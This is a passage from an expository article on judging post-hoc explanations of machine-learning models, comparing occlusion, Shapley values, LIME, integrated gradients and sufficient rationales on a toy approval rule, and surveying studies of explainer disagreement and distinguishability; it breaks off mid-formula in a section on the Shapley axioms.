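# Quality criteria for post-hoc explanations when each explainer leaves its own mark

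## Post-hoc explanations and the explainers that produce them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced by a separate procedure, called an explainer, after the model has been trained. People want these explanations because many models that score loan applications or read medical scans are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Dozens of explainers exist, and two of them often give different explanations for the same output of the same model. Sometimes the differences are so regular that the explainer can be identified from the explanation. This makes an explanation's quality hard to judge, because part of its content comes from the explainer and not from the model.

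A model is a function f that turns an input into an output. The input is a list of features, x = (x1, ..., xd), such as an applicant's income and age, the words of a review, or the pixels of an image. The output f(x) is a number, which may be a probability, a score, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation of the output.

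*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses "explanation" for any information that the model provides to the user. Most work on explaining single decisions deals with two narrower forms: attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the output, and rationales, which name a set of features without giving them numbers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) illustrates both with a model that gives the sentence "The movie was very good" 4 stars out of 5. An attribution might credit "good" with 3 of the stars and "very" with 1, while a rationale might be the set {"very", "good"}.

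Most explainers need to remove a feature to see what changes, but most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature. The explainer therefore replaces the feature using a baseline, which is a reference input, or distribution of inputs, that represents the feature's absence. For images, the baseline is often an all-black picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including a vector of zeros, the population average and a sample from the training data.

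Some models need no explainer. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) gives linear regression, decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, as examples. Self-explanatory models, as Camburu calls them, fall between these and opaque models. One module makes the prediction and another, usually trained alongside it, produces the explanation. This joint training can make the predictions better or worse, whereas a post-hoc explainer leaves them unchanged.

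The post-hoc approach as a whole faces a standing objection. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable by design, and that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs but don't describe how it reasons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the milder claim that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

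In contrast, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that many of the best classifiers are not readable, and that an explainer that treats the model as a closed box can work on any of them, including future ones. Rudin's advice seems right when a readable model performs as well as an opaque one. Otherwise, people using an opaque model still have to pick an explainer, and the choice matters even for a model with three inputs.

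### The approval rule

Suppose an application succeeds if condition 1 holds and at least one of conditions 2 and 3 holds. The variable xi is 1 when condition i holds and 0 when it does not. The model outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and (x2 = 1 or x3 = 1), and 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all three conditions hold, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), so an absent condition takes the value 0. There are only eight possible inputs.

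| Conditions present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This rule is a good test case because anyone can read it without a post-hoc explanation. The table fully describes the model, so if two explanations of the decision differ, the difference must come from the explainers.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give an example of a rule of this shape. They discuss a college admissions classifier and an applicant, Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. Passing the exam together with either of the other two facts is enough to admit him.

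### Four explainers on the same decision

Occlusion, the simplest of the four, removes one feature at a time and records how far the output drops. The name comes from work on images. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering different parts of a picture with a grey square while monitoring the classifier's output. In the approval rule, removing condition 1 gives the input (0, 1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing condition 2 gives (1, 0, 1), where the output is still 1 because condition 3 is enough. Removing condition 3 doesn't change the output either, so the attribution is (1, 0, 0). Occlusion takes little compute, since it needs one run of the model on the full input and one more for each feature.

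Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. When used as an explainer, the method starts from the baseline, adds the features of the real input one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of adding the features.

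Three conditions can arrive in six orders. In four of them, condition 1 comes second or third, and the output turns to 1 when it arrives. In the other two, condition 1 comes first, and the output stays at 0 until the next condition arrives, which is condition 2 in one order and condition 3 in the other. Each condition's attribution is the share of orders in which its arrival turns the output to 1, which gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

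Camburu gets the same proportions from a hypothetical model that scores the taste of a beer from its review. The model gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, which requires the word "Tastes" and at least one of the two adjectives. The Shapley values of the three words are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which are 0.6 times the attributions above.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of d features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, therefore mostly relies on estimates or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

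LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near the input with a linear function. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits the linear function to the results, using a limited number of features. The function's coefficients are the attribution.

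The approval rule needs only a simplified form, which uses all eight inputs instead of a random sample, weights them equally and drops the cap. The least-squares coefficient of a condition is then the average output over the four inputs where it holds, minus the average over the four where it does not. This gives 3/4 − 0 = 3/4 for condition 1 and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for each of conditions 2 and 3. The fitted function is −1/4 + (3/4)x1 + (1/4)x2 + (1/4)x3, and the attribution is (3/4, 1/4, 1/4).

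The linear function matches the rule at (1, 1, 1) but gives 1/2 at (1, 0, 0), where the rule gives 0. No linear function could match the rule everywhere, because condition 2 matters only when condition 1 holds. The three attributions add up to 5/4, although the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. The constant term, −1/4, makes up the difference.

The equal weights also affect the result. If each absent condition halved an input's weight, much as LIME favors nearby copies, the same fit would return (8/9, 2/9, 2/9). With equal weights, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, another quantity from game theory, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing*. Other weights make the same fit produce occlusion or Shapley values.

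The last explainer searches for rationales, which are sets of features. A rationale is sufficient if the values of its features fix the decision whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Darwiche and Hirth call a rationale that is both sufficient and minimal a sufficient reason.

For the approval rule, one can check every set by hand. If conditions 1 and 2 hold, the output is 1 whether or not condition 3 does, so {1, 2} is sufficient. {1, 3} is sufficient for the same reason. {2, 3} is not, because the output is 0 when condition 1 does not hold. No single condition is sufficient, and the full set {1, 2, 3} is sufficient but not minimal. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

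Checking every set is infeasible for a large model. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the usual shortcut for neural networks, which starts with all the features and tries deleting them one by one. Each deletion is kept only if a verifier, a program that proves the output cannot change within some range of inputs, certifies that the remaining features are sufficient. The result is minimal but can depend strongly on the order of deletion. In the approval rule, trying to delete condition 3 before condition 2 ends at {1, 2}, and the reverse order ends at {1, 3}, so a single run finds only one of the two rationales.

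### Four correct answers

Each of these explanations follows from its definition without error, and anyone can check the arithmetic against the table of eight outputs. Someone who knew the methods could still identify the explainer from its answer alone. Sixths come from averaging over six orders, and quarters come from averaging over groups of four inputs. Zeros for two conditions that can stand in for each other point to occlusion, and only the search for rationales produces a pair of sets without numbers.

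The explanations also leave out different information. To see what one omits, we can look for another rule that would have received the same explanation at (1, 1, 1).

| Explainer | Explanation of the approval | A different rule with the same explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 0, 0) | Approve if condition 1 holds |
| Shapley value | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | Approve if condition 1 holds, or if 2 and 3 both hold |
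| Unweighted linear fit | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | Approve if condition 1 holds, or if 2 and 3 both hold |
| Minimal sufficient rationales | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | None, among rules where meeting a condition never hurts |

These differences matter to an applicant, because someone who meets only condition 1 fails under the approval rule but succeeds under either alternative. The pair of rationales does best on this test, but it does not rank the conditions. Darwiche and Hirth also warn that a decision can have very many sufficient reasons, so the complete list may be too long to read.

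Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation to prefer. Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is the most complete, because it divides the whole output among the features and accounts for their interactions. They object that removing features one at a time can give almost no importance to features that matter together, as occlusion does with conditions 2 and 3. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that Shapley values also mislead, by assigning importance to irrelevant features and overlooking relevant ones, and reports that this happens rather frequently in classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. The approval rule does not have these problems, since each of its three conditions gets a positive Shapley value and appears in at least one rationale.

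Camburu is more permissive, holding that both kinds of explanation are valid and suit different uses. In the beer review, equal values for "good" and "refreshing" do not show whether the model needs both words or only one, but the rationales do.

Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, is the natural standard to try first, but there are several ways to measure it and they may disagree. In the approval rule, the model is fully known and every calculation is right, yet there are still four answers, so it remains unclear what should count as a better explanation.

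## Telling explainers apart by their explanations

In the approval rule, attributions in sixths indicate the Shapley value, and attributions in quarters indicate the unweighted linear fit. Explanations of real models rarely contain such simple fractions, so identifying the explainer is a statistical problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two explainers, runs the chosen one on a random input, and shows an observer only the explanation. The observer then guesses which explainer produced it. Distinguishability is the accuracy, above chance, of the best possible classifier at this task.

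The best classifier always picks the explainer more likely to have produced the given explanation. If two equally likely explainers give explanation e with probabilities P(e) and Q(e), the classifier's accuracy A is half the sum of max(P(e), Q(e)) over all possible explanations. The score D = 2A − 1 runs from 0, where the classifier does no better than chance, to 1, where it is always right. With m equally likely explainers, chance accuracy is 1/m and the score becomes (A − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

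The definition refers to the best classifier because a weaker observer can miss real differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) makes this point about the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine's answers from a human's. People can fail because the answers are too similar, or because they differ in ways people don't notice. Nobody can be sure of having the best classifier, but if some classifier beats chance on explanations outside its training data, D must be above zero, and its accuracy gives an estimated lower bound on D.

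An explanation is unique to the explainer if none of the other explainers considered would have produced it. The phrase "unique to the explainer" seems to have no established origin in the research literature. When every explanation is unique to its explainer, D is 1. An explanation can stop being unique when another explainer is added to the comparison.

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) uses "explainer distinguishability" to mean whether one explainer gives distinct explanations for different cases, rather than whether explainers can be told apart. An explainer that always returned the same unusual explanation would do badly by that standard, even though it would be easy to identify.

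### Why disagreement is a separate matter

Two explainers disagree when they explain the same output differently. This can happen even if an observer couldn't tell the explainers apart, and an observer may be able to distinguish explainers that agree.

If one explainer returns the Shapley values φ and another returns 2φ, they always rank the features identically. For the approval at (1, 1, 1), the first gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and the second gives (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), so an observer can tell them apart by their totals, 1 and 2. For a denied application, both give only zeros, and the observer has to guess. If all eight inputs are equally common, three are approvals, so the best accuracy is 3/8 + (5/8 × 1/2) = 11/16 and D is 3/8. If the observer receives only explanations of approvals, D is 1.

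In this example, whether an observer can tell φ from 2φ depends on the set-up. An observer who rescaled every attribution to add up to 1 could not tell them apart. If the model's output varies continuously, an observer who doesn't see the output can mistake a doubled attribution for an ordinary attribution of a larger output.

Two explainers that independently rank seven features at random produce the same ranking only once in 5,040 cases. But because both draw from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance at identifying which explainer produced a ranking. The search for a minimal sufficient rationale behaves similarly if it deletes conditions in random order. Two independent runs on the approval rule return different rationales half the time, but a rationale cannot be used to identify the run that produced it.

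An observer who has the model and the input can rerun deterministic explainers and tell them apart whenever their results differ, but someone who sees only explanations has to rely on regularities that hold across many inputs.

### Different algorithms with the same output

Integrated gradients is an explainer for models whose output changes smoothly with the input. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates each feature's effect on the output along the way. The attribution of feature i is

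φi = (xi − x′i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the model and α is the fraction of the path covered.

The approval rule is defined only for zeros and ones, so it has no gradient. The function F(x) = x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3) matches the rule on all eight inputs and is also defined between them. It is multilinear, or linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three variables equal α. The derivative with respect to x1 is then 2α − α², which integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The derivative with respect to x2 is α(1 − α), which integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and x3 gives the same result. The attribution is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which equals the Shapley values.

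The match can be explained by imagining that each condition arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. At time α, each of the other conditions is already present with probability α, and the derivative of the multilinear function with respect to condition i is the average change in output if condition i arrives at that moment. Averaging this change over all times is the same as averaging it over all orders of arrival, which is how the Shapley value is calculated. So an observer can't tell the two explainers apart from their explanations of any approval or denial under this rule.

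The result depends on F's values between the eight inputs. Replacing x1 with x1² leaves all eight outputs unchanged, but integrated gradients then returns (5/6, 1/12, 1/12), so the observer can tell the explainers apart again.

Other pairs of algorithms give the same results on whole families of neural networks. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, cite a proof for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. On these networks, the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards from the output one layer at a time, gives the same result as multiplying each feature by its gradient. Sarpong and Commey point out that such equivalences can be found only through the mathematics of the methods, not by comparing heatmaps.

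### The study that named the disagreement problem

*Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, three other attribution methods and explanations based on attention weights, which some networks use to combine the words of a text. It tested them on two kinds of network trained for language tasks and found that in most cases none of the methods agreed. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and also asked practitioners what they count as disagreement.

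Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all of whom used explainers such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that explanations disagreed. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

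All but one of the 25 said that attribution sizes are not directly comparable across explainers, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear fit and SHAP returns Shapley values. Krishna and colleagues therefore built six measures that ignore size. Four use only the top k features of each explanation, ranked by absolute value. Below, Ta and Tb are the two top-k sets, # counts the members of a set, n is the number of features compared, and di is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. The last two columns apply the measures to the approval at (1, 1, 1) with k = 3. Ties remain ties, and zero counts as neither positive nor negative.

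| Measure | Formula | Shapley value and linear fit | Shapley value and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | #(Ta ∩ Tb) / k | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | #(features in both sets with the same rank) / k | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | #(features in both sets with the same sign) / k | 1 | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | #(features in both sets with the same rank and sign) / k | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6Σdi² / (n(n² − 1)) | 1 | 1 |
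| Pairwise rank agreement | #(pairs of features in the same order) / (n(n − 1)/2) | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value and the linear fit agree completely by all six measures, although their totals, 1 and 5/4, are enough to tell them apart. The practitioners had good reason to ignore size when comparing what explanations mean, but size may be the most useful feature for a classifier that identifies the explainer.

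The experiments covered four datasets: COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants; German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants; AG News, a collection of news sentences sorted by topic; and photographs of everyday objects. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on both COMPAS and German Credit. They used a recurrent network (an LSTM) for the news and an image network (ResNet-18) for the photographs.

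Two of the six explainers, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input and observe the output. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values through a weighted linear fit. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient; Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input; and integrated gradients. The team ran the explainers that rely on sampling until more samples made little difference, and KernelSHAP covered all 128 subsets of features on COMPAS. Sampling noise can therefore explain little of the disagreement.

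For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. On the news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

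The highest and lowest rank correlations both came from the photographs. The correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which treated patches of the image as features, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

Later accounts often reduce these results to one number. For example, Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation across the six methods and four tasks was below 0.5. The text of the original study doesn't give this median. For each dataset and model, the study shows averages for each pair of explainers and uses box plots to show the spread of values. These separate results are more informative than a single median, which would mix rankings of seven personal attributes with rankings of thousands of pixels.

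In a second study, 25 academics and practitioners compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. In 68% of responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had chosen the defendant on whom the two rankings matched best for each pair, so a random choice might have produced more disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP's explanation 66.7% of the time it was offered and Gradient × Input's 7.0% of the time.

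Of the 19 people who answered questions about their own work, 14 (74%) had encountered disagreements there, a somewhat smaller share than in the interviews. The paper's headline figure of 86% refers to 12 of these 14, who resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Twelve people are enough to show that the difficulty is real but too few to estimate how common it is.

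### Classifiers that read explanations

The agreement measures compare two explanations at a time. Measuring distinguishability requires training a classifier on many explanations and testing whether it can identify their source. Two groups have done this, each testing for a different source.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether retraining a model changes its explanations. They trained networks of the same design repeatedly, varying only details that should not matter, such as the random seed or the order of the training data. They explained the test images with SHAP or integrated gradients and trained a logistic regression to predict which of two networks an explanation came from. If this classifier's accuracy is M, the separability of the two networks is S = 2|M − 0.5|, the same rescaling as in D. The consistency of a design is 1 minus the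 average separability over all pairs compared.

For four small image networks trained on handwritten digits, M was between 0.973 and 0.979 for every pair. The networks were about equally good at reading digits, yet a simple linear classifier could nearly always identify them from their SHAP values. Larger networks trained to detect fluid in chest X-rays had a consistency of 0.33, which means they could be told apart with an average accuracy of about 83%. Support vector machines, whose training involves much less randomness, had a consistency of 0.94, or an accuracy of about 53%.

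Watson and colleagues also considered standard statistical tests, but the p-values were so small that they rounded to zero. Such tests could confirm that the explanations differed, but not show by how much. A classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret, but they report training accuracy, which can be too high when a classifier has memorised its examples. Their control, which compares a network with itself, can't detect this. It presents every explanation twice with opposite labels, so any classifier must score exactly 0.5.

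Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, guarded against memorisation by testing on new models. They asked whether explanations reveal that a model relies on a spurious signal, a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. They added a small square, a stripe or random noise to pictures of simple shapes. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new images. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

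When the artifact was a stripe, heatmaps (attributions displayed as images) scored 0.83, explanations that pointed to influential training examples scored 0.88, and concept-based explanations scored 0.71. Artificial explainers that returned only noise scored between 0.49 and 0.52, as they should. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious signals in forms that people can't see. This is another reason not to define distinguishability by what a human reader notices.

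Cardozo and colleagues also connect the classifier to information theory. An observer facing two equally likely sources lacks one bit of information. The average amount an explanation supplies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations, and a perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, is 1 minus that divergence. In the example of φ and 2φ, the explanation supplies the whole bit for an approval and nothing for a denial, or 3/8 of a bit on average. They still report accuracy, because real classifiers are rarely good enough for their loss to give a reliable estimate of the divergence.

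In both tests, the classifier predicts something about the model, not the explainer. The label is the training run in the first test and whether the model relies on a spurious signal in the second. The explainer stays the same throughout each test. To measure distinguishability, one would instead keep the model fixed, run several explainers on the same inputs, and train the classifier to predict which explainer produced each explanation.

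### What is known about the explainers themselves

No published study seems to make this swap for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and similar explainers. Researchers have often measured how much explainers disagree, but they still largely infer from other evidence whether explainers can be told apart.

The best such evidence comes from a simulation by Koenen and Wright, who examined the distribution of attributions over 1,000 test cases. They trained a network to predict X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, where X1 follows a standard normal distribution. The plain gradient gave X1 an attribution close to 1 in every case, since the output always rises by about one unit when X1 does. Gradient × Input gave it roughly the value of X1 itself, which varies around zero. Only about 5% of draws from a standard normal distribution lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If the plain gradient's attribution always stayed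 within that range, an observer who saw only the attribution for X1 could name the right explainer about 97% of the time.

The same simulation suggests that other pairs would be much harder to tell apart. Koenen and Wright found integrated gradients so similar to DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a baseline, that they showed results for only one of the two.

The length of a rationale can be enough to identify its explainer. *The Explanation Game* (2020) compared the words that different explainers selected for text classifiers. By construction, one of its attention-based explainers always selects at least as many words as another. An explainer that erases words one at a time shared 85% of its words with one attention-based explainer and only 14% with a model trained to select its own rationales. The first pair is presumably harder to tell apart, but overlap on the same text measures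 agreement and can't confirm this.

Language models leave clear marks on what they write. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which model had answered a set of prompts. It was highly accurate, and shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced its accuracy. However, these were general answers, not explanations of a decision.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, studied something closer to explanations: the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. They had one language model describe how two others' reasoning differed and mark those traits in new examples. A logistic classifier then used the marked traits to identify which model had written each example. Across 12 models and five sets of questions in science, mathematics and coding, the classifier was right 80–100% of the time when the two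 models differed substantially in size, family or specialism, and less often when they were closely related. The distinguishing traits included circular reasoning in smaller models and a coding model's tendency to sometimes use Python functions for mathematics.

In that experiment, each model both answered the question and wrote the reasoning, so the marks could come from differences in how the models solve problems as well as in how they explain. A test of language models as explainers would have several of them explain the same decisions by one other model. No such study seems to have been published either.

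The closest thing to a direct test compares a human explainer with an automatic one. *A Turing Test for Transparency* (2021) asked people to judge whether an explanation of a text classification came from a person or an automatic explainer, and most could not tell. This is a reason not to assume that every explainer leaves an obvious mark, but it does not show whether two automatic explainers are as hard to tell apart.

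A direct test would not be hard to run. For the COMPAS network alone, Krishna and colleagues applied six explainers to 1,482 test cases, producing 8,892 explanations with known sources. A classifier could be trained on the explanations for some defendants and used to predict which explainer produced each of the rest, first from the attributions themselves and then from the feature rankings alone. The difference in accuracy would show how much of each explainer's mark comes from scale and how much from which features it ranks highest.

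## What the explainer contributes to an explanation

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that occlusion, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which usually give different results, all return exact Shapley values if the model is linear and the baseline is zero. For f(x) = 3x1 + 2x2, they all give (3x1, 2x2). In a non-linear model, a feature's effect can depend on its own value and on the values of other features, so the explainer must choose which values to use. Much of what the explainer contributes to the explanation comes from this choice.

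### Five choices behind an attribution

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that cause attributions to differ: the value function, the reference (their term for the baseline), the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. Every explainer they cover involves at least one of these choices, which users rarely see.

The value function, v(S), is the output an explainer assigns when only the features in the set S are present, so it defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients, and the model used only three of its ten features. When they calculated v(S) by averaging the output over patients with the same values for the features in S, the other seven features still received credit, but when they filled in absent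 features from a single baseline, those seven received none.

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with the model f(x1, x2) = x1x2 at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from a baseline of (0, 0). It gives (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0), because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Koenen and Wright's simulation shows the same effect across many cases. One feature in the simulation has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the output. Its attributions centre on about 2 with a baseline of zero, and on about 0 with a baseline of average values.

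The path is the route from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, while the Shapley value averages over routes that change one feature at a time. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, compares the two on f = min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. On the straight line, x1 is always the smaller value, so the attribution is (1, 0). If the features change one at a time, the output rises only when the second one changes, and averaging over both orders gives (1/2, 1/2). The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

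The same paper defends the straight line as the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features get equal credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the symmetry condition applies only when two features have equal values and equal baselines, so a path can be straight in those cases, bend in all others, and still satisfy it. Singling out the straight line requires a further condition, such as that attributions stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change.

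The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs an explainer uses. Take f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. Switching the feature off by setting x to a baseline of 0 doesn't change the output, since sin(π) and sin(0) are both 0, so an explainer that only switches features on and off assigns it zero attribution. An explainer that adds a little noise to x finds a slope close to −π. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, use sine functions like this one to show that on-off tests are unreliable for continuous features.

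Conservation rules apply to explainers that pass credit backwards through a network, and they set the total credit each layer must pass on. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function x1x2x3 with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0. If the explainer splits credit equally at each multiplication, the attribution is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) when the network computes (x1x2)x3 and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) when it computes x1(x2x3). Both networks compute the same function, for which the Shapley value of each feature is 1/3.

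### Explainers as local approximations

Han and colleagues show that eight explainers can all be described as finding the linear function that best approximates the model near the input. The explainers differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which they compare the two functions, and in the loss, which measures the mismatch. In symbols, the explanation is

g* = arg min over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)],

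where f is the model, x0 the input, G the class of linear functions, ξ a random alteration of x0 and ℓ the loss.

| Explainer | Neighbourhood of x0 | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x0 plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x0 plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | x0 plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Random points on the line from zero to x0 | Gradients |
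| Gradient × Input | The end of that line, shrinking to x0 | Gradients |
| LIME | x0 with random features set to zero, favouring copies close to x0 | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x0 with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x0 with one feature set to zero | Drop in output |

The gradient rows follow from the fact that a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, namely its list of coefficients. The mean of a set of gradients is the list of coefficients with the smallest average squared distance from them, and SmoothGrad is this mean over noisy copies of the input. For integrated gradients, the altered inputs are fractions of x0, and differentiating with respect to the fraction multiplies each gradient by x0.

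The algorithms for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, look quite different, but they converge to the same attributions as the number of samples grows. The description fits occlusion least well, because occlusion's linear function approximates the drop in output rather than the output itself. Han and colleagues leave out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because these can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

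The framework leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any function in G can achieve. However accurate an explanation g* is on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the input where g* has its largest error. That error is at least d(f, G), because no function in G has a smaller worst-case error than d(f, G). The new neighbourhood is the line from x0 to that input. For the approval rule, with absolute error and linear functions that may include a constant, d(f, G) is 1/3. The largest error of the function −1/3 + (2/3)x1 + (1/3)x2 + (1/3)x3 is 1/3, and no linear function has a smaller one. When the model is linear, d(f, G) is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere.

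The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it concerns the largest error on a neighbourhood constructed to contain the worst input, and that input may never occur in practice. It still establishes that "the best explanation" has no definite meaning unless one specifies a neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues found that the problem also arises on neighbourhoods people use in practice. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization life expectancy data, then altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely affect the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

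*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related result. Without assumptions about the model, explanations from common explainers add nothing to what a user already knows from the prediction. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust enough. A linear approximation near one input is compatible with almost any behaviour elsewhere, so the user needs some reason to think that the model doesn't change abruptly.

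### A rule for choosing, and an objection to it

Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer by model recovery, meaning that the explainer should return the model itself when the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. For continuous data, this criterion favours SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and C-LIME, as well as versions of integrated gradients and Gradient × Input that skip the final multiplication by the input. For yes-or-no features, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. None of these eight explainers meets the criterion for features with several discrete values, and for those they advise building a new explainer. The user still has to choose a neighbourhood within each group.

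Whether an attribution is correct depends on what one thinks an attribution should be. For the model f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the plain gradient returns 3, which is the model's coefficient, while Gradient × Input returns 6. Under model recovery, 3 is the right answer. Koenen and Wright hold instead that an ideal attribution for a linear model should be proportional to the coefficient times the feature's value, and that plain gradients are unsuitable for explaining individual predictions. They want to know how much the feature contributed, while model recovery tests whether an explainer shows how the output would respond to a change. Model recovery is a sensible test for someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour nearby, but it can't settle whether a user should want that or the feature's contribution.

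### What the Shapley axioms settle

A theorem about the Shapley value seems to make such choices unnecessary. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents SHAP values as the only attributions that are both consistent and locally accurate, building on Lundberg and Lee's claim that only one solution satisfies three desirable properties.

Shapley's original theorem uses four axioms. They concern a value function v on the subsets of a set N of d features:

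- Additive completeness (efficiency, in game theory): the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if adding either of two features to any set without them has the same effect, they get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four for every v. With #S for the number of features in S, it is

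φi = Σ [#S! (d − #S − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

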